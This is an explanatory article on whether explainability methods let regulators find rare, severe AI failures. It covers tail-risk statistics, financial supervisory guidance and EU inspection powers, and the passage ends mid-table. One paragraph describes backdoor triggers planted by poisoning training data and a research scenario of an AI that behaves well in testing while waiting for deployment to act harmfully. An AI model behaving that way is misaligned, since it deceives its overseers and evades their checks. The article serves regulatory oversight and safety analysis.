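# Whether explainability methods help regulators detect rare, severe AI failures

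## What is a rare, severe failure, and why does ordinary testing miss it?

Explainability methods give people a simpler account of why an artificial-intelligence (AI) model produces its outputs. People need these methods because a modern neural network computes each output from thousands to billions of numbers, called weights, which nobody can read as a list of reasons. A training procedure adjusts the weights to fit past data. An explanation method might show which facts counted most against a loan applicant, or imitate the network with a short set of rules.

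Banks use models to score borrowers, hospitals use them to read scans, and technology companies use them to answer questions from millions of people. Regulators cannot watch every decision, so explanations of how a model decides seem a natural tool for supervision. They suit faults that recur. For example, a lending model that penalises a postcode does so every day, so anyone who looks can find the pattern. Rare, severe failures are harder to find because they may occur once in a million uses, or only in conditions that no test has covered, yet a single one can do more harm than all the everyday errors combined. Whether explanations help to find them depends first on what "rare" and "severe" mean in numbers.

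### Average, tail and worst case

A model is a function that takes an input x (a loan application, an X-ray, a typed question) and returns an output f(x). Each use has a loss, a number that measures the harm it does in pounds, injuries or any other unit. Average performance is the expected loss over the inputs that the model normally receives. *Learning with CVaR-based feedback under potentially heavy tails* (2020) describes expected loss as the de facto standard in both the theory and practice of machine learning. Developers hold back some data, run the model on it and report the average loss.

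Two models can tie on that measure and still differ greatly in the harm they can do. Suppose that each makes 10,000 lending decisions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions without loss | 9,000 | 8,999 |
| Decisions with a small loss | 1,000 at £100 | 1,000 at £50 |
| Decisions with a large loss | none | 1 at £50,000 |
| Average loss | £10 | £10 |
| Loss at the 1% quantile | £100 | £50 |
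| Average of the worst 1% | £100 | £549.50 |
| Largest loss | £100 | £50,000 |

The last three rows describe tail risk, the probability and size of rare, very harmful outcomes. The quantile, which banks call value-at-risk, is the smallest figure that at most 1% of losses exceed. Model B looks safer on this measure because the quantile shows where the worst 1% of losses begins, but not how large those losses are. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) accounts for their size by averaging them, which for Model B means one loss of £50,000 and ninety-nine of £50. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) calls a model with a low mean error and a heavy upper tail unsafe for this reason.

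The 1% share is a choice. At 100%, CVaR equals the ordinary mean, and as the share shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the largest possible loss. *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk* (2021) gives the version for a finite test, which averages the k largest of n losses. Setting k = n gives the mean, and setting k = 1 gives the maximum.

The worst case is the most harmful output from any input in a stated set (the certification set), however unlikely that input is. It can exceed anything in the table. An input that no ordinary customer submits has no weight in an average, even an average over the tail, but the worst case accounts for it if the regulator includes it in the set. This matters when somebody might submit such an input on purpose.

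Improving average performance does not necessarily improve performance in the worst cases, and the two goals can conflict. Löhr and colleagues give an example with two possible outcomes whose true probabilities are 80% and 20%. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the forecast with the best average is the true one, 80/20. If only losses above 0.5 matter, the best forecast is roughly 61/39. Working through the example shows that switching to this second forecast raises the average loss from 0.50 to 0.59 but cuts the larger of the two losses from 1.61 to 0.93.

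All of these measures depend on what counts as a failure, so a regulator's choice of definition can determine which model looks worse. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, under three definitions. The first counts only harmful answers, the second adds failures to refuse, and the third also adds gibberish. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, produced gibberish in 6.10% of answers, while Google's Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.14%.

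### What a clean test record proves

Model B fails badly once in 10,000 decisions. A test on 1,000 random decisions has about a 90% chance of missing that failure. When it does, Model B's measured average loss is about £5, compared with £10 for Model A, so the more dangerous model looks safer.

If a failure has probability p in each use, and uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)^n, and the expected number is n × p. For example, if p is one in a million, the chance of seeing the failure in 10,000 tests is about 1%. At ten million uses a day, the same failure occurs about ten times a day.

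Those volumes are realistic for language models. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Larger simulations can detect rarer failures, but only up to a point. OpenAI's "deployment simulation" estimates how often a model misbehaves in conversations that resemble real use, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) reports that once events become rare enough, the simulation can't measure their rates precisely.

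How much reassurance does a test with no failures give? Suppose that n independent tests all pass. The probability of that result is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule for samples above 30 and urges surgeons to remember it when they read of complication rates of zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety staff apply it to side effects that no trial participant had. It also warns that a firm that treats the upper limit as an estimate may list an unobserved side effect as more common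 than it is.

Testing an AI model 10,000 times without a failure rules out failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. At ten million uses a day, the model could still fail 3,000 times daily. A firm would need three million tests without a failure to lower that limit to one in a million, and even then the model could fail ten times a day.

Small specialist test sets give much weaker evidence that failures are rare. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) examines a neural network that classifies X-ray images of welds, which engineers inspect because a bad weld can rupture a pressure vessel. The network identified all 60 welds in the test set with "lack of penetration", where the metal has not fused through the joint. By the rule of three, it could still miss up to about 5% of such welds, and in the paper's cost table they are the most expensive type to leave unrepaired.

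In the best-known calculation, from the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock worked out how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, which matches Kalra and Paddock's result from the exact formula. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet drove roughly 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

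That calculation covers the easier case, in which nobody dies during testing. To estimate the fatality rate to within 20%, the testers would have to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are far more frequent (77 reported per 100 million miles), so a test in which nobody is injured would need only a few million miles. The rarer the failure, the more miles it takes to measure its rate, which makes a safer car harder to certify.

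The number of test miles required also depends on the benchmark. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, used a different criterion, a "Vision Zero" objective for fatal crashes, and concluded that fleets in California, the United States as a whole and China needed only millions of miles. For Sweden, where human drivers already have very few fatal crashes, his figure was 1.9 billion miles. He reads the result as good news for road testing, but the Swedish figure fits the general pattern that rarer failures take more miles to test for.

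Requiring tail measures instead of averages would help a regulator with Model B only if the test data contained the £50,000 loss. With 10,000 tests, an estimate of the average loss in the worst millionth of cases (the conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, at that level) depends on a single observation, the largest loss in the sample. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, prove that where extreme losses are possible and tail data are scarce, one observation can change which model appears to have the lower CVaR, even when the true difference between them is clear.

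### Four sources of rare failure

The sampling formula treats each test as a random draw with a fixed chance of failure. Real failures are rare for different reasons, and the reason affects what further testing can achieve and what an explanation could show.

The most familiar source of rare, severe failures is an unusual input. The model makes a bad error on a case that few people present, such as a borrower with a high income and no credit history, or a scan from a type of machine missing from the training data. Running more tests helps in proportion to their number, provided that the test inputs come from the same population as those in real use. Jones and colleagues distinguish two ways that testing can fall short. The inputs in real use may differ in kind from the test inputs, or they may be of the same kind but far more numerous. Better sampling can reduce the first problem but not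 the second.

A rare state of the world can also turn ordinary outputs into disasters. Di Francesco and colleagues account for this in their formula for model risk, which multiplies the probability of each state of the world by the probability of each output in that state and by the resulting harm, then adds up the results. A mortgage model can score each applicant sensibly and still ruin a bank when house prices fall everywhere at once. An official British review of the 2008 financial crisis, which Di Francesco and colleagues quote, blamed trust in sophisticated models that failed to account for extreme events and for the links between risks. The rule of three is falsely reassuring here because the tests are not independent. Ten thousand mortgages from one calm year test the model on many applicants but under only one set of economic conditions.

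Language models add a third source, the unlikely random output. They normally pick each word at random according to computed probabilities, so the same question can receive a safe answer thousands of times and a harmful one once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. For each request, they took one answer from each model with the randomness switched off and then 10,000 with it on. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests with the randomness off, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them in 10,000 attempts. For Olmo-3-7B, the best of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

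An automatic judge scored those answers, and with so many attempts, even rare mistakes by the judge matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would produce a "harmful" result for about 63% of requests. Olmo's rate under the same judge was 17.9%, which suggests that false alarms were much rarer than that, at least on Olmo's answers. Despite this uncertainty, the finding that one answer per question is a poor test still holds.

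The last source is a hidden trigger, a feature of the input that switches on harmful behaviour in a model that otherwise behaves well. A saboteur can plant one by adding doctored examples to the training data, so that a particular phrase makes a programming assistant write insecure code. Random testing is nearly useless against it because the phrase may have no realistic chance of appearing in a test, while the saboteur can use it at will. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a related possibility with no saboteur, in which an AI system with harmful aims might behave well throughout training and wait for real use. The trigger is then any sign that the testing is over. The center, a research group that works on the theory of AI safety, expects such a system to occasionally mistake testing for real use. It would therefore have a small chance of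 behaving harmfully during testing, but probably too small for testers to find an example.

### The main kinds of explanation

Five kinds of explanation recur in the debate. A model that predicts whether a borrower will default can illustrate them all.

Feature attribution divides the credit for one output among the input variables. SHAP, a widely used method, does this with the Shapley value from game theory. It adds the variables one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each one makes. Suppose a credit model predicts a 20% risk of default for a typical applicant, 26% given this applicant's income, 34% given only their record of missed payments, and 44% given both. Income adds 6 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its share is 8. Missed payments add 14 or 18, so their share is 16. The shares sum to the 24 points that separate this applicant from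 the typical one. LIME, another common method, makes many small changes to the application, records the model's outputs and fits a simple weighted sum to them. For images, a saliency map marks the pixels that most affect the output.

A surrogate model is a simple model trained to imitate a complex one. For example, an analyst might run the complex model on a large set of applications, then train a decision tree with a dozen branches to reproduce its answers. The tree summarizes the whole model, whereas an attribution concerns one applicant.

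A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had £3,000 more income. To find such a change, a program searches inputs similar to the real application for the point where the decision flips. The same kind of search can also find trivial changes that flip a decision when they should not. Di Francesco and colleagues list counterfactual analysis among the techniques that help to identify sources of model risk.

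A readable model needs no separate explanation because its rules fully describe how it works. For example, a scorecard might add 20 points for each missed payment and refuse anyone above 100. Such a model may be less accurate, since the designer has to keep it small enough for a person to follow.

Inspecting a model's internals means examining the computations between input and output. In a neural network, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what these numbers represent and how one layer's values produce the next layer's. A researcher might find a pattern of activations that appears whenever an application mentions bankruptcy, then alter the pattern and observe how the decision changes.

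### Access and fidelity

The choice among these methods depends on what the investigator is allowed to access. Black-box access means permission only to send inputs and see outputs. Eshra and colleagues study commercial language models under this restriction, using prompts and responses without the weights, the activations or the probabilities that the model assigns to each word. Black-box access is enough for surrogates and for the basic versions of LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search. White-box access means permission to inspect weights and internal computations. Mechanistic interpretability requires it, and so does the method of Angell and colleagues, who alter a model's activations to make harmful answers more common and then correct for the change. A regulator's legal powers determine which kind of access it can obtain.

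An explanation is also only as good as its fidelity, which is how closely it matches what the model does. Average fidelity measures the match over normal inputs, for instance as the share of applications on which a surrogate and the original agree. Pointwise fidelity requires a close match at every input in a stated set, so it is measured by the largest disagreement in that set. The two measures can differ greatly when failures are rare. Suppose a model behaves sensibly except on one input in a million, where it does something disastrous, and a surrogate copies the sensible behaviour everywhere. The surrogate agrees with the model on 99.9999% of inputs but omits the failure that a safety regulator needs to know about.

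### How an explanation could reveal an untested failure

A test shows a program's output for one input, while a description of how the program computes its outputs also covers inputs that nobody has tried. For example, a hospital program might multiply a standard dose by the patient's weight divided by 70 kilograms, and enter 999 as the weight when that field is empty. If every test patient has a recorded weight, the program passes every test. But a pharmacist who reads the formula and the default value can see that a patient with an empty weight field will receive about fourteen times the standard dose.

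The Alignment Research Center hopes to do something similar inside neural networks. Its example is a system whose output is catastrophic only if it is too large in 20 particular directions at once. If researchers could identify an internal feature behind each direction, and each feature were independently active on one input in a hundred, all 20 would be active together with probability 10^−40. No feasible amount of sampling would produce such an input, but researchers could see from the network's structure that it is possible. The estimate depends heavily on the independence assumption, because features that tend to occur together would make the catastrophe far more likely. The center reports that in its experiments so far, the approach has not outperformed importance sampling, a statistical method that deliberately samples rare events more often and then corrects for the oversampling.

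The pharmacist had two advantages that an outside investigator of a large model usually lacks. The formula was the program itself, so it was perfectly faithful at every input, and it was short enough to read in full. Feature attribution offers neither advantage. It also starts from a particular input, so someone must already have found or guessed a case worth explaining. A surrogate model covers many inputs at once, but if the analyst fits it to ordinary applications, almost nothing in the fitting makes it match the original model on extraordinary ones. Even an exact explanation of a mortgage model doesn't predict the next fall in house prices, so an investigator has to combine the explanation with a view of how the world might change.

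## What can regulators demand to see, and what do they use explanations for?

Regulators want explanations for at least four purposes: to justify a decision to the person it affects, to check that a model is sound, to catch illegal practices, and to find dangers nobody has identified yet. An explanation that serves one purpose well can be useless for another. Financial supervisors mostly use explanations to check that models are sound. They tend to guard against rare, severe failures with other tools, such as extreme scenarios and limits on a model's use. European law goes further by letting authorities inspect a model directly, though often only after other methods have failed.

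### What an explanation is for

Official definitions of explainability reflect different purposes. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) compared several of them in *Managing explanations*, written for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) that supports financial supervisors. US agencies define explainability as how an AI system "uses inputs to produce outputs", which is what someone checking the model needs to know. The definition from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, focuses on the affected person and requires easy-to-understand information about how the system reached its result.

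A person whose mortgage application fails wants to know why, and perhaps what to change. A counterfactual explanation suits this purpose, but it covers one past decision, so it can expose a severe failure only if the failure happened to that applicant. Some failures also produce no complaint. For example, a borrower who gets a loan the bank should have refused has no reason to ask for an explanation, yet those are the loans that lose the bank money.

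Validation, the banking term for checking that a model is sound, requires a view of the whole model. Validators ask whether its data, assumptions and methods suit the job. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which show what drove one output, from global explanations, which describe general patterns in a model's behaviour. They consider global explanations more important to developers, validators and regulators. For example, a global explanation might show that a credit model treats higher income as a sign of higher risk, and a validator could then ask why.

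International capital rules require banks' own credit models to give "plausible and intuitive" results. But Dutch regulators, cited in the BIS paper, point out that an AI model can produce unintuitive results and still estimate credit exposure better than a traditional model. For rare failures, accepting a bad model matters more than rejecting a good one, because a model's general pattern can look sensible to every validator even if its outputs on a handful of inputs are disastrous.

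Checking for a forbidden practice is easier in one respect, because the regulator knows what to look for. Suppose a lender refuses 30% of applicants from one ethnic group and 20% from another, although their finances are similar. With 1,000 applicants from each group, the gap is more than five times as large as chance would typically produce, so the regulator can detect it from the decisions without an explanation. An explanation then helps find the cause, such as a postcode that stands in for ethnicity. This works because such discrimination affects many decisions, whereas 2,000 applications would almost certainly contain no one-in-a-million failure.

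Regulators searching for unknown dangers have no complaint or list of forbidden variables to start from. They need the explanation to lead them to a failure, as the formula in the hospital program led the pharmacist to the missing weight. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe several regulators' practices, and the closest to this purpose is that of FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor. Where firms had to justify an AI system's decisions to clients, auditors or FINMA itself, FINMA examined what drove the results and how the system behaved under different conditions, to judge whether the results were robust as well as plausible.

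### What financial supervisors expect

Banks in several countries follow rules on model risk, the harm that can result from a faulty or misused model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that many of these rules never mention explainability. It is implicit in requirements that a bank document a model's logic and limits, that independent staff validate the model, and that senior managers understand it well enough to challenge it.

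Four documents show what regulators expect now. The Federal Reserve issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* jointly with two other US banking agencies. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority published *SS1/23* in 2023, and Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published *Guideline E-23*. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate securities markets around the world, published *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* in 2026. The documents differ in how they treat generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence.

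| Document | Who it is for | Date | Legal force | Generative and agentic AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Issued 17 April 2026 | Not enforceable | Out of scope |
| Prudential Regulation Authority | Banks and similar firms with permission to calculate capital using their own models | In effect since 17 May 2024 | Supervisory expectations | No exclusion; covers models "regardless of technology" |
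| OSFI | Federally regulated financial institutions | Takes effect 1 May 2027 | Supervisory expectations | Covers AI and machine learning in general |
| IOSCO | Supervisors of securities markets | Issued 25 May 2026 | Non-binding | In scope |

The American guidance replaced a framework from 2011 that dealt more directly with extremes. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the version of that framework that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted in 2017, told banks to test models in "scenarios that are outside the range of ordinary expectations" and to try extreme input values to find the boundaries beyond which a model stops working. Trying extreme values could have exposed the fault in the hospital program, since a tester might have entered an impossibly high weight.

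The 2026 text has no equivalent passage. The agencies instead list tests a bank may choose, such as running the model on data the developers held back or on data from a different period. Data from a different period can show how the model handles rare economic conditions only if those conditions occurred in that period. The agencies also mention outlier analysis, which examines the cases where a model's output was furthest from the actual outcome, so it can reveal a rare error only after the error has occurred.

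The agencies also removed a warning about good results. The 2011 framework cautioned that staff are less likely to challenge a model when its output favors them, and that they may wrongly conclude the model is safe because its decisions have turned out well. A model that underestimates rare losses looks safe for years, because the bank makes more loans and reports higher profits until the losses arrive. In the new text, the agencies note only that managers may raise questions, particularly when outcomes are unexpected.

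Explanations have a small role in the 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and its partner agencies. Where validators cannot easily evaluate the theory behind a model, the agencies suggest "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models. They do not connect either method to rare failures. Their way of choosing models for close scrutiny could also miss some of those failures. The agencies rank models by purpose and exposure, and give portfolio size as an example of how to measure exposure. A model that prices a small portfolio of insurance against rare disasters might look minor by that measure, yet an error in it could cost the bank many times the portfolio's value. The model's purpose could still raise its ranking, since the agencies generally treat models that manage financial risk as riskier.

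Banks will face no supervisory criticism for departing from this guidance, although the agencies can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaches of law. The agencies no longer tell banks to test extreme inputs, but a cautious bank can keep doing so, as many presumably learned to do under the old framework.

They also leave out language models, on the grounds that generative and agentic AI are new and changing fast, and expect each bank to choose suitable controls for them. Other AI models remain within scope. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew the OCC's own handbook on model risk. The handbook had one of the few explicit American statements on explainability. For models whose soundness is hard to evaluate, it called for a judgement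 on whether the level of explainability suited the model's use. The bulletin also announced the agencies' plan to seek public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

British supervisors treat poor explainability as a source of risk in its own right. In *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23), the Prudential Regulation Authority expects model risk to be higher when a complex model is hard to explain in non-technical terms or when a model's output is hard to anticipate from its input. Banks should validate and monitor riskier models more rigorously, so opaque models get more scrutiny. Unpredictable output is a reasonable warning sign for rare failures, but it doesn't indicate how harmful the worst output could be. The British definition of a model includes those with qualitative output, such as written text, whereas the American definition covers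 only models that produce quantitative estimates.

Supervisors in both countries address severe failures that can arise from links between models, a problem that has little to do with explaining any single model. The American agencies tell banks to consider risk across all their models, because shared data or assumptions could make several fail at once. The Prudential Regulation Authority likewise treats overall risk as rising with the number of connected models and shared data sources. This guidance is relevant to rare events, such as a general fall in house prices.

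Canada's guideline leaves more to the institution. OSFI expects each institution to set explainability requirements, which may vary with a model's purpose, its autonomy, the law and its possible effect on customers. For a "black box" or autonomous model, the institution should consider whether it needs alternative controls. OSFI's examples of ways to manage the remaining risk include capital reserves to cover potential losses, more conservative models and contingency plans. These can limit the damage from a severe failure even if nobody understands how the model works.

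OSFI also expects developers to use data that represent the population a model will serve, partly because good data make the model's outputs easier to explain. Such data help measure average performance, but they contain rare cases only as often as the population does, so a bank that wants to examine those cases has to add them.

### Where current techniques fall short

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five technical limits that affect even supervisors who want to rely on explanations. An explanation may not match what the model actually did. A small change to the input may produce a very different explanation. An explanation that holds for one set of data may not hold for a wider population. Researchers have no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct or complete. A misleading explanation can also look plausible.

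All five can mislead an applicant or a validator, but two are particularly troublesome when searching for rare failures. An explanation that may not hold beyond the data behind it is least reliable for the unusual cases missing from that data. Without a measure of completeness, a regulator who finds nothing alarming in an explanation cannot tell whether the model is safe or the explanation has left something out.

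Research cited in the BIS paper also suggests that people can follow only about seven rules at once. A seven-rule summary of a model that makes millions of decisions has little room for exceptions. A longer summary could include more of them, but fewer people could follow it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that supervisors need training, since even models built to be readable can be hard to understand.

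Language models make all this harder. Because their output is partly random, an explanation of one answer is little help in understanding the others the model could have given to the same question. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also warn that a language model's written reasoning may sound human without reflecting how the model reached its conclusion. A bank that buys access to a language model may never learn what data its developer trained it on.

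Under the rules on model risk, a lack of explainability raises a model's risk rating, and supervisors expect the strictest checks on the riskiest models. A bank therefore has to explain most thoroughly the models it is least able to explain. It can avoid such models or settle for a weak explanation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose a third option, in which supervisors accept less explanation in return for other protections.

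### Waivers and safeguards

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, whose proposals are their own and not BIS policy, suggest that supervisors could be stricter about critical activities, requiring readable models or at least sufficiently informative explanations of opaque ones. They also suggest using several explanation techniques for a complex model, because one may not be enough. Firms would also have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, for instance by comparing how the two perform in scenarios with very different inputs.

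The BIS paper suggests that supervisors could waive part of the explainability requirement for a model whose performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler ones. The waiver would apply only where the shortfall in explainability is limited, and supervisors would consider how risky the model's use is. The rationale is that banning opaque models could stop banks from using better tools to manage risk. A model that spots more bad loans makes a bank safer, even if nobody can fully explain its decisions. But complex models do not always predict better than readable ones, according to Canadian research that the paper cites.

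Whether a waiver would increase tail risk depends largely on how the supervisor measures performance. Suppose the two lending models from the previous section compete for a waiver, where Model A is simple and Model B is opaque. A short test would probably miss Model B's one large loss, so a supervisor who compares averages would see a clear improvement and grant the waiver to the more dangerous model. The comparison across very different scenarios offers some protection only if one of them triggers the large loss.

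The safeguards that the paper pairs with waivers address rare failures more directly than its explainability requirements do. One safeguard is to test frequently whether a model gives stable, repeatable results, with outside parties running some of the tests. A tester could ask a language model the same question many times, but by the rule of three, even 1,000 safe answers in a row would leave a failure rate of up to 0.3% possible.

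Another safeguard is the circuit breaker, an automatic mechanism that stops a model in extreme or unexpected conditions. A bank might program one to suspend automated lending and send applications to human staff when unemployment rises above any level in the training data. The bank doesn't need to know how the model would fail at that level of unemployment. In guidance that the BIS paper summarises, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors similarly says that if an AI system may be unreliable in new conditions, insurers should make sure it fails safely or passes the decision to a person.

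A circuit breaker works only if its designers know which conditions to monitor. It suits unusual inputs and rare economic states, which a program can often detect from the figures. It protects less against a hidden trigger or an unlikely random output, because the input may look ordinary. A monitor that checks outputs might catch some of these failures, if it can detect a harmful output before anyone acts on it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also want banks to be ready to stop using a high-impact model as soon as they find a relevant flaw. That would limit repeated harm but would come too late if the first failure were catastrophic.

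For models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, the paper suggests allowing opaque AI only for certain kinds of risk, or applying a stricter output floor. An output floor prevents a bank's capital requirement from falling below a set percentage of what a standard formula requires. If the standard formula requires £100 million and the floor is 80%, the bank must hold at least £80 million, even if its own model calculates £30 million. The international banking rules known as Basel III already include such a floor for traditional models.

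The floor limits the damage from one specific failure, a model that badly underestimates risk, without anyone having to find the cause. But it can also make a bank hold more capital than it needs when the model is right, and it depends on the standard formula, which can itself underestimate risk in a crisis. Even so, a supervisor can calculate in advance how far the floor limits an error in the model. None of the explanation techniques in the paper offers a comparable guarantee.

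### What supervisors actually see

Financial supervisors learn about most models from the firms that use them. According to IOSCO, their usual sources are regular reports, inspections, discussions with firms, surveys and public documents. Only a few of the authorities it surveyed use real-time monitoring, for example to analyse trading behaviour. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to assess their own controls at least once a year. Banks need not submit the results routinely, but they should be able to provide them on request. A supervisor working from such material sees the firm's account of the model, including whatever explanations the firm chose to produce.

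These sources can still help with one kind of severe failure. IOSCO suggests that sector-wide surveys could record which AI systems firms use and how far they depend on the same suppliers. If a hundred trading firms rely on one model, a rare error could hit all of them on the same day. A survey could reveal that danger even though no single firm's explanation would. According to Investment Executive's *IOSCO takes on growing AI risk*, the full IOSCO report lists explainability among the risks that may emerge as technology changes. IOSCO followed the toolkit with a survey of industry practice, which the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026) said would cover governance, disclosure and record-keeping.

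Often the firm cannot see inside the model either. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the responding firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because other companies had supplied the models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues show that regulators respond to this problem very differently. Japan's Financial Services Agency accepts that a bank may have to validate a supplier's model using the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is the strictest, requiring firms to treat a supplier's model as unfit for use if they do not fully understand it.

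The new American guidance is closer to the Japanese position. The Federal Reserve and its partners acknowledge that a supplier may withhold code, data or methods, but they still expect the bank to understand the model's design and performance. In practice, a bank with only black-box access can vary the inputs, compare the outputs with those of other models and monitor results. A supervisor who inspects the bank will see no more than the supplier let the bank see, unless the law lets the supervisor approach the supplier directly.

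### Inspection powers in European law

The European Union's 2024 AI Act creates powers of this kind and also serves the other purposes of explanation. Article 5 bans certain practices, such as some forms of social scoring. Article 86 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include most credit scoring of individuals. It lets a person who suffers a significant adverse decision obtain a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right belongs to the affected person and covers one decision at a time, so it does little to uncover failures that have not happened yet.

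Article 13 is more relevant to rare failures. Developers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output. They must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, in which the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Developers can do this for dangers they have found or could reasonably predict, but they cannot warn users about a failure that nobody has foreseen.

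National authorities can demand the source code of a high-risk system under Article 74, but only if they need it to assess compliance and have found tests and documents insufficient. Source code has limited value for a neural network because it specifies how the network trains and runs, while most of what the network has learned is in its weights. An investigator with only the code could read all of it and still be unable to predict how the model treats an unusual applicant.

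The Act gives the European Commission broader powers over general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate such a model if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that the most capable models might cause. Because looking for dangers is an explicit purpose of the second kind of evaluation, the Commission does not need a complaint or a suspected breach to start one.

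For these evaluations, the Commission can request access through a programming interface or through "further appropriate technical means", including source code. A programming interface would normally let it send inputs and receive outputs. The wording of the second option could cover white-box access, although it does not mention weights. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations. Developers of the most capable models must do their own adversarial testing, deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour.

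## Why can a good summary of a model miss its most dangerous behaviour?

A summary can match a model on almost every input and still omit its one disastrous output. Many explanation tools are likely to omit it because they keep whatever accounts for the largest share of the model's typical behaviour.

A regulator could instead ask for a summary of the behaviour that worries it. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, use economic theory to work out when that is better and by how much. Their analysis covers a regulator and a lender, but it applies to anyone who oversees a model someone else built.

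### What a regulator controls through a summary

The lender trains a model to predict whether borrowers will repay, and wants the lowest average squared error (the square of the gap between prediction and outcome). The regulator wants something slightly different, such as similar treatment of ethnic groups or accurate predictions in a recession. It can't examine the whole model, because the model is too complex or the lender keeps it secret. It sees only a linear summary, the weighted sum of a few variables that best matches the model's predictions. The regulator announces the weights the summary must have, and the lender may then use any model whose summary has those weights.

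Let L(x) be the model that the lender would choose if left alone, and R(x) the one that the regulator would choose. Let x_S stand for the variables in the summary, b_L for the weights in the summary of L, and b_R for the weights that the regulator requires, which are those in the summary of R. In Proposition 1, Blattner and colleagues prove that the lender will use the model

f(x) = b_R · x_S + [L(x) − b_L · x_S].

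The first term is the summary that the regulator required. The bracket contains everything in the lender's preferred model that the summary leaves out. The lender keeps all of it because the part that a linear summary leaves out is uncorrelated with the variables in the summary. The lender's squared error therefore splits into two separate sums, one for the summary and one for the remainder. The regulator's weights affect only the first sum, so the lender's best remainder is the same whatever those weights are.

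The regulator thus has full control over what the summary shows, but no control over the rest of the model. Blattner and colleagues give the example of a company that lets a manager score job applicants by algorithm. If the company sees only how a college degree affects the score, the manager can still choose how the algorithm treats gaps in a CV. Where those gaps are more common among women, the scores can disadvantage women even after the company has approved the summary. Likewise, if a lender's model has a rare fault that the summary leaves out, the regulator's check would leave that fault unchanged.

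### Agnostic and targeted explainers

The regulator also chooses which variables the summary contains. One option is an agnostic explainer, which captures as much as possible of the model's overall behaviour. It uses the set of variables S that minimises

E[(L(x) − b · x_S)²],

where E is the average over applicants and b takes the best-fitting weights. A targeted explainer uses the set that minimises

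E[(L(x) − R(x) − b · x_S)²].

Theorem 2 applies when the lender and the regulator want different predictions for the same population. The regulator's best summary is then the targeted one, which explains the difference between their preferred models, L(x) − R(x), rather than the lender's model itself. The formula for f(x) implies that f(x) − R(x) is the part of L(x) − R(x) that the summary fails to explain, so the regulator does best by making that part as small as possible.

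Blattner and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two yes-or-no variables, a past default and a home-equity credit line, which lets people borrow against their house. We can add made-up numbers to turn this into a case of rare harm. Suppose the two variables are independent, and the lender's model adds £1,000 to the predicted loss on a loan for each one present. The regulator fears a fall in house prices, in which a credit line would add £11,000, and wants the model to allow for that risk.

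| | Past default | Home-equity credit line |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 |
| Added loss in the lender's model | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Added loss in the regulator's model | £1,000 | £11,000 |
| Share of the variation in the lender's predictions | 96% | 4% |
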